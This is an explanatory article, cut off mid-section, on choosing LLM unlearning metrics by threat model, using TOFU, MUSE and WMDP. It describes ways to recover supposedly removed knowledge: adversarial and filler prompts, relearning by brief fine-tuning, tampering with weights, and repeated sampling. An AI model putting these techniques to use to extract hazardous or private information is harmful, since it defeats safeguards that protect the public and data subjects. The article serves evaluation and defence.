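# Choosing unlearning metrics by threat model

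## What is unlearning, and what can different adversaries see of a model?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to remove the influence of chosen data or knowledge without retraining it from scratch. Research on it grew out of privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to make companies erase their personal data. A company can comply by deleting rows from an ordinary database, but a neural network stores what it learned from a document in the same weights as everything else. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) recounts how this turned the right to erasure into a research problem. Over the following decade, people came to want copyrighted books and dangerous knowledge removed as well as private records, and the models grew from small image classifiers to the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots.

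*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) contains twenty question-and-answer pairs on each of 200 fictional authors, all made up by the language model GPT-4. One of these authors is Jaime Vasquez, a true-crime writer from Santiago, Chile. Suppose a developer trains a model on all 4,000 pairs and is then asked to remove Vasquez's data. The twenty Vasquez pairs are the *forget set*, the data whose influence should be removed. The other 3,980 are the *retain set*, whose influence should stay. The model before the request is the *original model*, and an unlearning method turns it into the *unlearned model*. The *retrained model* is what the developer would get by starting over and training on the retain set alone. Maini and colleagues make retraining practical by starting from an existing model, whose training data cannot have included Vasquez, and fine-tuning it (training it a little further)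 on the retain set.

Ideally nobody could tell the unlearned model from the retrained one. Training involves chance, so the formal version compares distributions of models. In the definition that Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, give for approximate unlearning, for any set of possible models,

Pr(unlearned model falls in the set) ≤ e^ε × Pr(retrained model falls in the set) + δ.

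With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome of unlearning may be more than about 10.5 per cent more likely than it would be under retraining. If both are zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact. Developers can achieve exact unlearning if they plan for it before training. For example, a scheme called SISA splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and retrains only the model whose shard contains the deleted record. But Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, judge such schemes rarely practical for modern LLMs because they need a special training pipeline and extra storage. The schemes also don't work on a model that has already finished training. LLM developers therefore mostly make quick adjustments to the finished model, which carry no guarantee, and then have to measure whether the adjustments worked.

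### Data or knowledge

The term "unlearning" covers two aims, which Liu calls access revocation and model correction. In access revocation, someone withdraws data, as when a person withdraws their records or a publisher withdraws its articles. In model correction, the developer wants to remove knowledge or a behavior from the model, such as helping with a weapon, regardless of which documents it came from.

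The retrained model is the natural standard for the first aim, but hardly anyone builds one for a large model. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the size of the training data and to outside auditors' lack of access to proprietary datasets. The standard is still well defined, because there is a fact about how a model would behave had it never seen the Vasquez pairs, even if retraining one to find out is impractical.

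For the second aim there is often no such fact to appeal to, because nobody can say which documents make up the forget set. Liu gives the example of finding every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or piece of a word). The ideal result is also unclear. Liu asks what a model should take Joe Biden to be, if not a politician. And a model that never saw a given set of virology papers might still piece together much of their content from textbooks, so retraining without the papers would delete the data perfectly but could leave the dangerous capability in place.

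Even for Vasquez, a result can meet one aim and fail the other. Suppose the training data held three newspaper profiles of Vasquez and the writer withdraws one. A model retrained without it still gives the right birthplace, which it learned from the other two. That is a success if the aim was to delete the profile, but a failure if the aim was to make the model ignorant of Vasquez. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) reports an experiment on this difference, in which seven common metrics could indicate success on the chosen text even though the model had changed little on closely related text. Its running example is a novel and the fan fiction derived from it. Whether continued familiarity with the fan fiction counts against the method depends on the developer's aim, and the paper therefore urges researchers to distinguish privacy-oriented deletion from knowledge-based unlearning.

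### Suppression and removal

Suppressed knowledge is still stored in the model but does not show in ordinary output, while removed knowledge is no longer stored. Some formal definitions do not distinguish between the two. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) define unlearning as bringing the unlearned model's output distribution as close as possible to that of the retrained model. A model that still stores Vasquez's birthplace but always answers as though it did not fully meets that definition. Shankar and colleagues use "true forgetting" only for models whose internal representations also carry nothing attributable to the forget set. They define an intermediate level where those representations are weaker but still present, and they find no method that reliably achieves true forgetting.

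Four families of unlearning methods recur in the work on metrics. Most train the model on two losses at once, one to worsen performance on the forget set and one to preserve it on the retain set. These methods differ mainly in the forget-set loss. The formulas below follow *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

- Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, lowering the probability of each next token in the forget set. The loss has no floor, so the process can go on until the model produces gibberish.
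- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also lowers those probabilities, but with a brake. Its loss is (2/β) log(1 + r^β), where r is the model's current probability for a forget-set answer divided by the original model's, and β is a setting. Compared with gradient ascent, each push has a weight of 2r^β/(1 + r^β). That is 1 at the start, when r = 1; with β = 1 it is down to 0.18 once the answer has become ten times less likely.
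- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers. On forget-set text it drives the activations at a middle layer towards a fixed random vector, and the later layers have little to work with.
- Refusal training fine-tunes the model to reply "I don't know", or something like it, to questions about the forget set.

Ren and colleagues class the first two as attempts at removal and the last two as attempts at suppression, but a method's intention doesn't reliably predict its result. They reviewed later work on gradient ascent and concluded that it mostly trains a model to respond badly whenever forget-set material appears in the prompt, which is a form of suppression.

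Surveys disagree about when suppressing a model's output is enough and when the underlying knowledge must be removed. Ren and colleagues suggest that data protection law may demand removal, while suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge. Shankar and colleagues nearly reverse this, requiring true forgetting for hazardous knowledge, the intermediate level for personal data, and suppression for copyrighted text. Much of the disagreement can be resolved by specifying the attacker. Suppression may well be enough for a company that answers queries on its own servers, provided it holds up against hostile prompts. It is a weak defence once the attacker has a copy of the weights and can train the model further.

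### What an adversary can reach

In security research, a *threat model* is a description of what an attacker wants, what access they have and what resources they can use. Attackers can have different levels of access to a language model.

1. Text only. The adversary sends prompts and reads the replies. Every user of a chatbot has this much, and so does every customer of an API (the interface through which other software calls a model). The replies may have passed through the provider's filters, so a test at this level judges the whole service, filters included.

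2. Output probabilities. At each position a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and some APIs have passed part of this on to customers, usually for the few likeliest tokens. It can reveal a good deal. Ren and colleagues point to cases where a model fails to produce a forgotten answer and yet gives it a high probability. Many published metrics need the probability of an entire passage of the tester's choosing, which is more than such an API may return.

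3. A fine-tuning service. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer queries the copy without ever holding the weights. Only customers of providers that sell such a service have this access, and the provider can screen the uploads and cap the amount of training.

4. Full weights. The adversary can read activations, compute gradients (the directions in which changing the weights would change the output) and alter the model at will. Anyone who downloads an openly released model is in this position, along with the developer's own staff and whoever steals the files. Altering weights or activations to undo a safeguard is known as *tampering*.

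5. Weights together with the original model or part of the forget set. The forget set is often less secret than it sounds: a novel is in every bookshop, and much biology is in open journals. An adversary with even a small piece of it can attempt *relearning*, which means fine-tuning the unlearned model briefly so that the rest comes back. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, write this as an ordinary training problem that starts from the unlearned weights and minimises the loss on a small subset of the forget set. As for the original model, everyone has it who downloaded an earlier open release.

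If the original model is leaked or published, unlearning is futile against misuse, because someone seeking dangerous knowledge can use the original instead of attacking the unlearned version. In privacy cases, releasing the original may even create a new exposure, because an adversary who has both models can compare them, and their differences give clues about what was in the forget set.

The access levels do not nest perfectly. A customer of a fine-tuning service may never see the model's output probabilities, and a person with text-only access may own the novel the model was meant to forget and paste chapters into the prompt. Listing each thing an adversary has is therefore safer than naming a level.

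The usual names for these levels are loose. *Black-box* access is the first step above, *grey-box* access covers output probabilities or a fine-tuning service, and *white-box* access means holding the weights. In their survey, Shankar and colleagues define grey-box differently, as knowing the model's architecture or that a certain unlearning procedure was applied. Yet their grey-box attacks include relearning and optimising "soft prompts" (inputs made of raw numbers instead of words), and ordinary API access allows neither. A result labelled "robust to grey-box attack" therefore means little without the paper's definition of the term. According to the same survey, most published evaluations of LLM unlearning assume a black-box adversary.

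### Goals and budgets

Two adversaries with identical access can want different things. A novelist's lawyer may want *extraction*, which means getting the model to output training text word for word or nearly so. A person who has asked for deletion may want to know whether their record was in the training set at all. *Membership inference* tries to determine this from the model's behaviour, and it can succeed even if the model outputs no private facts. Someone planning to poison people wants correct, usable information and does not care about the wording. They rely on *elicitation*, which means choosing inputs that get the model to show what it knows, including jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past its refusals. If a model can paraphrase a whole novel but never quote it, the lawyer's extraction attempts will fail, but someone who wants the plot can still get it.

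The *attack budget* is the number of queries or training steps, or the amount of data or computation, that a test allows the adversary. Small differences in this budget can reverse a test's result. If a model gives the forgotten answer once in a hundred tries, one query will nearly always miss it, but 300 queries have about a 95 per cent chance of producing it at least once. (An adversary who does not know the answer must still recognise it among the other replies.) Small budgets can also be enough for tampering. Shankar and colleagues describe a test in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities of a model unlearned with RMU. But a bigger budget does not always make a better test. Qiu and colleagues warn that a strong enough attack can force a model to output almost anything, whether or not the model ever stored it.

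### The evaluator is not the adversary

A test can also use a different level of access from the adversary's. A developer who sells a model only through an API can still test it using the weights, the original model and the forget set. This is useful because one white-box test may reveal a weakness that would take thousands of prompts to find through the API, and because private weights may later leak or be released publicly.

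Suppose the developer trains a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input, and finds that it can pick out Vasquez's birthplace. The model still contains the information, but this doesn't show that any customer could extract it by prompting. The result is direct evidence against a claim that the model no longer stores the birthplace. If the developer claims only that API users cannot obtain it, the result is a reason to search harder for a prompt that works.

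The opposite mismatch is worse. An outside auditor with text-only access may have to judge a model that the developer is about to release openly. No number of prompts will show much about what a day of fine-tuning would do. Auditors may also lack the original model and a precise list of what the developer tried to delete, and without the training data they cannot retrain a model for comparison.

### Three benchmarks and a crowd of metrics

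Much of the evidence on unlearning metrics comes from three benchmarks, standard sets of data and tests. Each has a different use in mind.

TOFU, the benchmark Vasquez comes from, represents the case of a private person with a small trace in the training data, such as someone with one Wikipedia article. The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of 200 invented authors. Maini and colleagues built it to measure how closely an unlearned model resembles one that never saw those authors, and how well it still answers questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and the world in general.

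MUSE addresses copyright and privacy, using a Harry Potter corpus and a news corpus. Qiu and colleagues count 4.4 million tokens in its forget sets and 6.5 million in its retain sets. The tests have a model continue passages and answer questions, and they also check for privacy leakage. MUSE was also designed to show the effects of larger forget sets and successive deletion requests.

The safety benchmark, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The aim of unlearning here is a model that scores badly on these questions and normally on everything else.

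In TOFU and MUSE, the tester first fine-tunes a model on the material and then tries to remove part of it. Producing a retrained model for comparison therefore takes little compute, since the tester can fine-tune a second copy without the forget set. But this setup is less realistic, because a model may not store knowledge from a short burst of fine-tuning the way it stores pretraining knowledge. Ren and colleagues add that fine-tuned models forget things anyway, so some of the apparent unlearning may be ordinary forgetting. WMDP tests the removal of knowledge a model picked up in its real training, and it has no retrained model to compare with. Unlearning is still mostly laboratory work. Qiu and colleagues note that experiments rarely use models with more than 10 billion parameters, and when Ren and colleagues looked in 2025, they found no commercial product that openly offered unlearning.

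There are far more metrics than benchmarks. After reviewing over 180 papers, Qiu and colleagues compare 18 benchmarks and sort the measures of memorisation alone into ten categories. Seven assess the text a model produces, using methods such as exact matching, word overlap, and grading by people or another LLM. The other three use the model's output probabilities. Membership inference is separate from these ten categories, as are the groups of metrics for general ability, robustness to attack and efficiency. Ren and colleagues add watermarks planted in the training data and several measures of internal representations.

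History explains this variety better than design does. Privacy researchers took membership inference from the study of privacy attacks and kept the retrained model as their standard. Researchers worried about copyright needed to detect copying, so they used existing exact-match and overlap scores. Safety researchers used exam-style questions and later added jailbreaks from security testing. Among the overlap scores, BLEU comes from machine translation, and ROUGE, which measures how much of a reference text reappears in a model's answer, was first used to grade automatic summaries. ROUGE is now by far the most common of these metrics. Qiu and colleagues list 47 papers that use it, against 19 for the truth ratio, which Maini and colleagues designed for unlearning and which compares a model's probabilities for right and wrong answers. Grading by an LLM is less common than the classical scores,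 although *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) argues that it is often more accurate and that the classical scores' failures remain largely unexplored.

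## What do prompt tests show about a model reached only through an API?

A developer who keeps the weights and sells access through an API can settle for suppression, as long as customers cannot get forbidden information out of the service, such as help with a pathogen or a client's confidential records. The obvious test is to send prompts as a customer would and count how often that information appears in the replies.

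The number of leaks a prompt test finds depends on how the tester words the questions, what the grader accepts as a leak and how many attempts the test allows. It also needs to be compared with the number for a model that never learned the facts, because such a model will sometimes guess them.

### Multiple choice and the 25 per cent line

WMDP's questions have four options each, so successful unlearning should bring a model's score down towards the 25 per cent expected from blind guessing. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) reports that Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored 66.5 per cent on the biology questions before unlearning.

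There are 1,273 of those questions, so random guessing would score between about 22.6 and 27.4 per cent in 95 tests out of 100. A score of 30 per cent is therefore more than luck, but it doesn't prove hazardous knowledge. Anyone with school biology can sometimes rule out an implausible option, and WMDP has no retrained model to show how much that alone would raise the score. A score far below 25 per cent more often means that the model has stopped giving letters at all than that it is avoiding the right ones, which would require the knowledge to identify them.

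Jang and colleagues scored the answers both by the letter the model wrote (output scoring) and by whichever of A, B, C and D had the highest logit, regardless of the text (logit scoring). A logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The difference matters for RMU because the RMU version of Zephyr answered only 37 per cent of the original questions with a bare letter. The other replies were unusable as answers, and a tester can count them as wrong, give them the 25 per cent that guessing would earn, or leave them out.

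The table applies these rules to RMU and to ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), another method that changes the weights. "Filler" means the testers put unrelated Hindi text before each question. The row with credit for guessing is calculated from the published rates.

| Accuracy on WMDP biology, per cent | RMU, original questions | RMU, filler | ELM, filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output: replies without a letter count as wrong | 14.3 | 15.4 | 57.3 |
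| Output: replies without a letter earn 25 per cent | 30.1 | 30.6 | 57.6 |
| Output: replies without a letter left out | 38.7 | 39.2 | 58.0 |
| Highest logit among the four letters | 30.2 | 30.7 | 57.1 |

One RMU model thus scores from 14 to 39 per cent on the same questions. The lowest figure is the closest to what a customer would get, since a customer has no use for gibberish, but it doesn't show deeper forgetting than a chance score would. The highest figure covers only the questions that the model answered with a letter, and those may be the easier ones. Where RMU gave no letter, its logits picked the right option 25.2 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. Jang and colleagues conclude that bad formatting mostly isn't hiding answers. That conclusion holds for the four letters, but a tester can also compare the probabilities of the full answer texts. A study that did so found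 that the right answer still ranked first on most previously answered questions in 14 of 23 unlearned models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026).

ELM's score depends heavily on the prompt and hardly at all on the scoring rule. Under logit scoring, ELM scored about 30 per cent on the original questions, level with RMU, but 57 per cent when the filler text came first. The filler also raised the score of an ELM version of Llama-3-8B from 34 to 59 per cent and that of a Mistral-7B version from 29 to 47. Most other rewordings, including translations into about ten languages, changed the ELM scores much less. A tester who had tried only the original questions and the translations would have judged the two methods equally good. RMU held up against every prompt in this set, but an untested prompt might still raise its score as the filler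 raised ELM's.

Four of the eight methods in the study resisted reworded prompts but also lowered the model's general ability, as measured by tinyMMLU, a 100-question test of ordinary academic knowledge. A badly enough damaged model passes any test of forgetting, so a low hazard score means little without a score for general ability. Customers who receive only text never see logits, so a gap between the output and logit scores is only a reason to look for a leak.

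### Free-text answers and their graders

Multiple-choice tests don't resemble most customer questions, which rarely come with four options. Picking the right answer from a list is also easier than producing it, so a model can do well on these tests and still be little help to someone who needs to be told what to do. Open questions are closer to real use, but the answers need a grader.

*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) lists two common graders besides LLM judges and ROUGE-L, a form of the word-overlap score ROUGE. Cosine similarity turns the reply and the reference answer into vectors and measures the angle between them. An entailment score uses a language model trained to decide whether one text implies another, and gives 1 if the reply implies the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. Open questions have no equivalent of the 25 per cent line for guessing, because some answers,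 such as a fictional author's gender, are much easier to guess than others, such as the title of a novel.

All of these graders look for the answer itself, but a customer may still be able to infer it from other replies. For example, a model might not give the birthplace of the writer Jaime Vasquez but still name the hospital where Vasquez was born. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) test for this in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* They collect the related facts a model still gives, along with its confidence in each, and have an LLM judge whether the forgotten fact can be inferred from them. After calibrating the LLM judges against human evaluators, they found that the usual tests overestimate unlearning.

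### Attack success on TOFU

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, a study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, shows what adversarial prompting can reveal and how much the results depend on the grader. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on all of TOFU and applied six unlearning methods to it. Microsoft Research presented the work in the blog post *Forgotten, or just hidden?* that November.

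Four of the methods change the model's weights: NPO, SimNPO (a simplified version of NPO), RMU, and AltPO (which also rewards plausible alternative answers). The other two steer the model through its input without changing the weights. Gupta and colleagues first measured Forget Quality, which compares the unlearned model's behaviour on the forget set with the retrained model's; values near 1 mean little measured difference. With two authors to forget, the four weight-changing methods scored between 0.765 and 0.999. The two input-based methods scored 0.266 and 0.405, and fell almost to zero with twenty authors to forget. Gupta and colleagues therefore attacked only the weight-changing methods, so the study has no attack results for input-based unlearning.

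The attack used 40 questions about the two authors in eight styles, including role-play, claims of authority and requests to complete a text. A second language model wrote the prompts and reworded those that failed. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the reference answer it revealed. The attack success rate is the share of replies that scored above 0.2.

| Method | Forget Quality | Attack success, per cent |
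|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 |
| No unlearning | not applicable | 87.5 |

On these figures, unlearning achieved very little. Some of the recoveries are beyond doubt. One reply from the NPO model reproduced a reference answer of more than twenty words about how the professions of an author's parents had shaped his style, and no model could guess that wording. Gupta and colleagues conclude that good results on ordinary questions don't show that a model will resist strategic ones.

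The size of the effect is uncertain because the judge makes mistakes in both directions. One of the researchers graded ten replies without seeing the judge's scores and agreed with the judge on seven. The judge had flagged seven of the ten as leaks, but two of those were wrong answers. In one, SimNPO described an author's parents as an architect and a journalist, while the reference answer has a florist and a game developer. The judge scored this reply 0.739. The reply shares 11 of the reference answer's 14 words in the same order, since TOFU answers tend to repeat the question. The judge's scores correlate closely with ROUGE-L across all 1,280 replies (0.924), but this is weak evidence that its scores are accurate, because word overlap would make the same mistake. The judge also missed a correct answer, which it scored at 0.190, just under the threshold. Ten hand-picked replies are too few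 to estimate an error rate, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge.

The study reports no attack success rate for a model never trained on the two authors, a control that would settle much of this. Such a model would also produce fluent, wrong sentences in the TOFU style, and the judge might pass a good number of them. It would also guess some answers correctly. The paper's featured example of a recovered fact is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a stranger could guess from the surname. If a never-trained model scored 10 per cent, the figures in the table would be strong evidence of leakage, but if it scored 60 per cent, most of the apparent leakage would be lucky guesses and judging errors.

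It is also unclear how much of the result is due to the attack prompts. One of the eight styles is close to a plain question with a request for a full factual answer, and it succeeded 77.5 to 82.5 per cent of the time, above the average for three of the four methods. The gap between Forget Quality and attack success may therefore come less from the prompts than from the change of metric. Forget Quality compares two models statistically, while attack success is a judge's verdict on individual replies. Running the same judge on replies to the unaltered questions would separate the two explanations.

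Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven languages, without any attack, and found leaks in only 33 of 1,116 replies, or 2.95 per cent. The rate was 10 per cent in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. This test used a different grader, which counted a leak when ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, exceeded 0.3. Word overlap is a poor way to detect leaks across languages, because an Arabic reply that gives away the answer shares almost no words with an English reference. The paper doesn't describe translating the replies, so the grader may partly explain the low rate. The paper also gives no figure for the original model, so it is unclear whether unlearning worked in Hindi or whether a small model answers badly in that language.

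Attack success rates from different papers are hard to compare because each paper uses its own attacks. Besides the eight styles here and the rewordings by Jang and colleagues, *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* audits six unlearning algorithms with five prompt-based methods. Even within the Microsoft study, the questions that leaked most under one unlearning method were only weakly related to those that leaked under another (correlations between −0.02 and 0.29), so a developer can't assume that one model's weak spots will appear in the next. How much a failed search for a working prompt shows depends on how thorough the search was, so some developers also use tampering tests as a rough guide to untried prompts.

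### Asking more than once

Chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can get different replies. Benchmarks mostly use greedy decoding instead, which always picks the most likely token and so gives the same reply every time. If the first word of a forgotten answer has a probability of 10 per cent and another word has 60 per cent, greedy decoding will never show the answer, but sampling will start on it in about one reply in ten. Reisizadeh and colleagues illustrate why the rest of the answer tends to follow. Once the first revealing token has been sampled, the model assigns much higher probabilities to the next ones.

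If a question leaks with probability p in each reply, the chance of at least one leak in k replies is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 1 per cent, the chance of at least one leak in 100 replies is about 63 per cent. The formula applies to one question asked repeatedly, and using an average leak rate across many questions can give a badly wrong result. For example, 100 questions might have an average leak rate of 1 per cent. If each question leaks in 1 per cent of its replies, asking each one 100 times exposes about 63 answers. If one question always leaks and the others never do, the same number of replies exposes only one answer.

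Reisizadeh and colleagues turn this into a metric, leak@k, defined as the expected score of the most revealing reply among k. With a yes-or-no grader this is the probability of at least one leak. Their estimator draws n replies per question, with n larger than k, and counts the number of leaks, c. It then works out what share of all possible batches of k replies would contain at least one of those leaks:

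1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 leaks in 200 replies and k = 100, the answer is about 75 per cent. Putting the observed rate of 1 per cent into the simpler formula gives 63 per cent, and on average that shortcut comes out too low. Neither calculation helps much after a clean run. Zero leaks in 200 replies is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of nearly 1.5 per cent, and at that rate 100 replies would contain a leak almost four times in five.

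Across TOFU, the news part of MUSE and WMDP, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that leakage rose sharply with k, the number of replies sampled per question, for nearly every existing method. The ranking of the methods stayed largely the same as under greedy decoding. A single greedy answer may therefore be good enough to choose between two methods, but it is a poor guide to how much either will leak in use. Their own method, RULE, collects the most revealing replies during unlearning and adds them to the forget set. On TOFU it kept leakage close to zero for up to 128 replies. But RULE trains on the same forget-set questions that are used in the benchmark, so the result may not carry over to reworded questions.

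*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) had already evaluated the distribution of a model's answers instead of single answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues object that its evaluation draws many samples but scores each one separately and averages the scores, which hides what a persistent user could get. They also object that it looks at token probabilities without checking whether a reply reveals the unlearned fact, and they criticise its remedy, which makes the model's output less random. The average is still useful for describing what an ordinary customer will see in one reply, but the maximum is the better measure when someone can request 100 replies.

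Scoring by the maximum can also count a lucky guess as a leak. In one MUSE example, the question is which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland, and the answer is 669. A model unlearned with NPO gave an irrelevant reply under greedy decoding, but the worst of its 64 samples contained 669. The worst of 64 samples from the retrained model also contained it, though that model had never seen the article. The new number was probably going to be close to 666, so a model could easily guess it in 64 attempts. The retrained model's leak@k, at the same k, is therefore the baseline to compare against.

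### Slightly altered questions, and filters that pass the test

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that unlearning benchmarks are weak measures of progress even when users are well-meaning. They found that 82 per cent of 72 unlearning papers from 2024 relied on separate sets of questions about forgotten and retained material. A method can do well on such a test by sorting questions into these two groups, but real questions can't always be sorted this way.

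One test on TOFU joined two questions into a single prompt, one about an author to forget and one about an author to keep. In one example, a retrained model made up an answer about the first author and got the second right. A model trained to prefer refusals declined to answer either question. ECO, a method that uses a classifier to spot forget-set questions and then scrambles them, didn't flag the prompt and answered both questions correctly, leaking information about the forgotten author. Across the full set of pairs, ECO and the refusal-trained model more often treated the whole prompt as forbidden, and their scores on the retained authors dropped sharply. Gradient ascent, which had looked weaker on the standard questions, was barely affected.

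One test on WMDP altered only the harmless questions, replacing a wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the unlearning data, and leaving the right answer unchanged. Average accuracy fell by 12 per cent for the original Zephyr model and by 27 per cent for the RMU version. In college biology, the drops were 2 and 20 per cent. A customer of the RMU model could therefore get worse help with legitimate biology when a question happens to contain such a term, and the standard retain score does not measure this.

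Thaker and colleagues then passed TOFU without unlearning anything. Their filter substitutes a fixed refusal whenever the question or the reply contains the full name of an author on the forget list. It blocked every forget-set question when the list had two or ten authors, and 99.7 per cent when it had twenty, missing one question-and-answer pair that used only the author's surname. It let through every answer about the other authors.

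WMDP is harder to filter by keyword, so Thaker and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise its questions, repeating an experiment from Thaker's earlier paper with Maurya and Smith, *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024). The classifier did no better than chance when trained on the texts that WMDP supplies for unlearning. When trained on some of the questions and tested on the rest, it reduced biology accuracy from 63.7 to 31.7 per cent, about as far as RMU did (31.2), and kept 49.4 per cent on general virology, where RMU fell to 25.9. RMU did better on cybersecurity, reducing accuracy to 28.2 per cent, compared with 39.8 for the classifier. ECO's apparent success on WMDP depended on a line naming the subject, which the testing software puts before each question. The harmless subjects often had "college" in their names, and ECO's classifier had learned to rely on that word.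 Without the line, its accuracy was 37 per cent.

If a few lines of string matching can get a near-perfect score on a benchmark, that score is not evidence that a method removed anything from the model. *Guardrail Baselines* therefore recommends running such baselines as a check on new metrics and methods. But the filter does keep the information from customers, which is what the API provider promised, and it costs less than unlearning and does less damage to the model's other answers.

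The developer should still test the provider's filter with the same rewordings, attacks and repeated sampling as an unlearned model, and should run those tests on the service as customers will use it. TOFU's questions nearly always include the full name, but a customer might misspell Vasquez or ask about "the true-crime writer from Santiago", and a reply could then describe the author without triggering the filter. Thaker and colleagues also want papers to state whether the API returns probabilities, whether it limits the number of queries and whether its replies are random, since each of these affects how to interpret a score.

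The filter gives no protection against anyone who downloads or steals the weights, because they can run the original model without it.

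## Which metrics show that a protected text can no longer be reproduced?

Copyright mostly protects the wording of a text, not the information in it. A chatbot that summarises a novel's plot usually doesn't infringe copyright, but one that recites three pages of the book may well do so. A publisher therefore needs to know whether anyone can still extract the book's text, which is a narrower question than whether the model has forgotten the book. A copy with a few changed words can also infringe, and a test that counts only exact matches will miss it.

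### Four ways to measure copying

An invented novel contains the sentence "The keeper sold his boots and walked into the sea", and each of its ten words counts as one token. When a tester gives the model the preceding page, the model continues under greedy decoding with "The keeper took off his boots and went to bed".

**ROUGE-L** finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here it is "The keeper his boots and", which has five words. Dividing that by the length of the model's text gives the precision, P, and dividing it by the length of the original gives the recall, R. The usual score combines them:

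F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Both texts have ten words and their longest common subsequence has five, so ROUGE-L precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. The longest unbroken run of copied words is three, but ROUGE-L counts words that appear in the same order in both texts even when other words separate them.

**Exact memorisation** is the share of tokens that the model would get right if the tester corrected it after every mistake. The tester feeds in the true text and checks at each point whether the model's likeliest next token is the correct one:

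EM = correct guesses / length of the passage.

Suppose the model gets only "sold" wrong, ranking it second, behind "took". Its score is 9/10, even though it never produces the sentence under greedy decoding. Common phrases also raise the score, because any competent model can guess some of the words.

**Extraction strength** depends on how much of the passage the tester must supply before the model completes the rest word for word. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, recommend it over four other candidates, including ROUGE-L and exact memorisation. If L is the length of the passage and k is the smallest number of tokens that is enough,

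ES = 1 − k/L.

Here the tester must supply "The keeper sold", so k is 3 and the score is 0.7. Exact memorisation counts the model's mistakes, whereas extraction strength depends only on the position of the last one. If the model's only mistake were at "sea", exact memorisation would still be 0.9 but extraction strength would be zero.

**Probabilistic extraction** replaces greedy decoding with random sampling. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n tries have at least a probability p of producing it exactly. The chance of success in one try, q, is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens. If "sold" has a probability of 0.3 and each of the other nine words 0.9, q is 0.3 × 0.9⁹, or about 11.6 per cent. The repeated-sampling formula then gives the number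 of tries needed:

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

For a 95 per cent chance of seeing the sentence at least once, n is 25.

| Metric | Result for the sentence | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.5 | The model's text |
| Exact memorisation | 0.9 | The likeliest next token at each point |
| Extraction strength | 0.7 | Greedy completions from chosen points |
| Probabilistic extraction | 11.6 per cent per try | Token probabilities, or many samples |

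A tester can measure exact memorisation and extraction strength from the model's text output, without probabilities, if the API lets them turn off random sampling and make the model continue a given passage. Many chat services allow neither, and a chatbot may comment on a pasted passage instead of continuing it. Measuring extraction strength takes only about six requests for a 50-token passage, because a model that can finish the passage from one point can also finish it from every later point, so the tester can use binary search.

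Probabilistic extraction is quick if the tester can see the probability of every token in any passage they choose. Hayes and colleagues checked this method against 1,000 samples for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results agreed. A tester who can see only the model's output text has to draw samples, and will usually miss a passage that appears once in a million tries.

Hayes and colleagues give an example from the open model Pythia 12B in which the metrics differ widely on real text. They supplied 50 tokens of a training document and looked for the next 50. The model's first choice was right for 36 tokens, the correct 37th token ranked second, and the remaining 13 were first choices again. Greedy decoding therefore departed from the text at the 37th token and didn't return to it, so the standard yes-or-no test would record no extraction. Sampling from the 40 most likely tokens had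 a 16.2 per cent chance of producing all 50, so 17 tries would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one copy. On the same figures, exact memorisation is 0.98, but extraction strength is only 0.26 because the single mistake came late. A low extraction strength therefore doesn't rule out a perfect copy within a few tries.

The greedy output in that example differed from the original in only 16 per cent of its tokens, and many readers would call that a copy. Hayes and colleagues therefore define a looser version of their metric that also counts outputs within a chosen distance of the original.

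Extraction rates also depend on the length of the passage. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a model will produce a given 32-token passage in 3.4 per cent of tries but a 50-token passage in 0.5 per cent. Earlier studies used both lengths, so their extraction rates are not directly comparable.

### What MUSE separates

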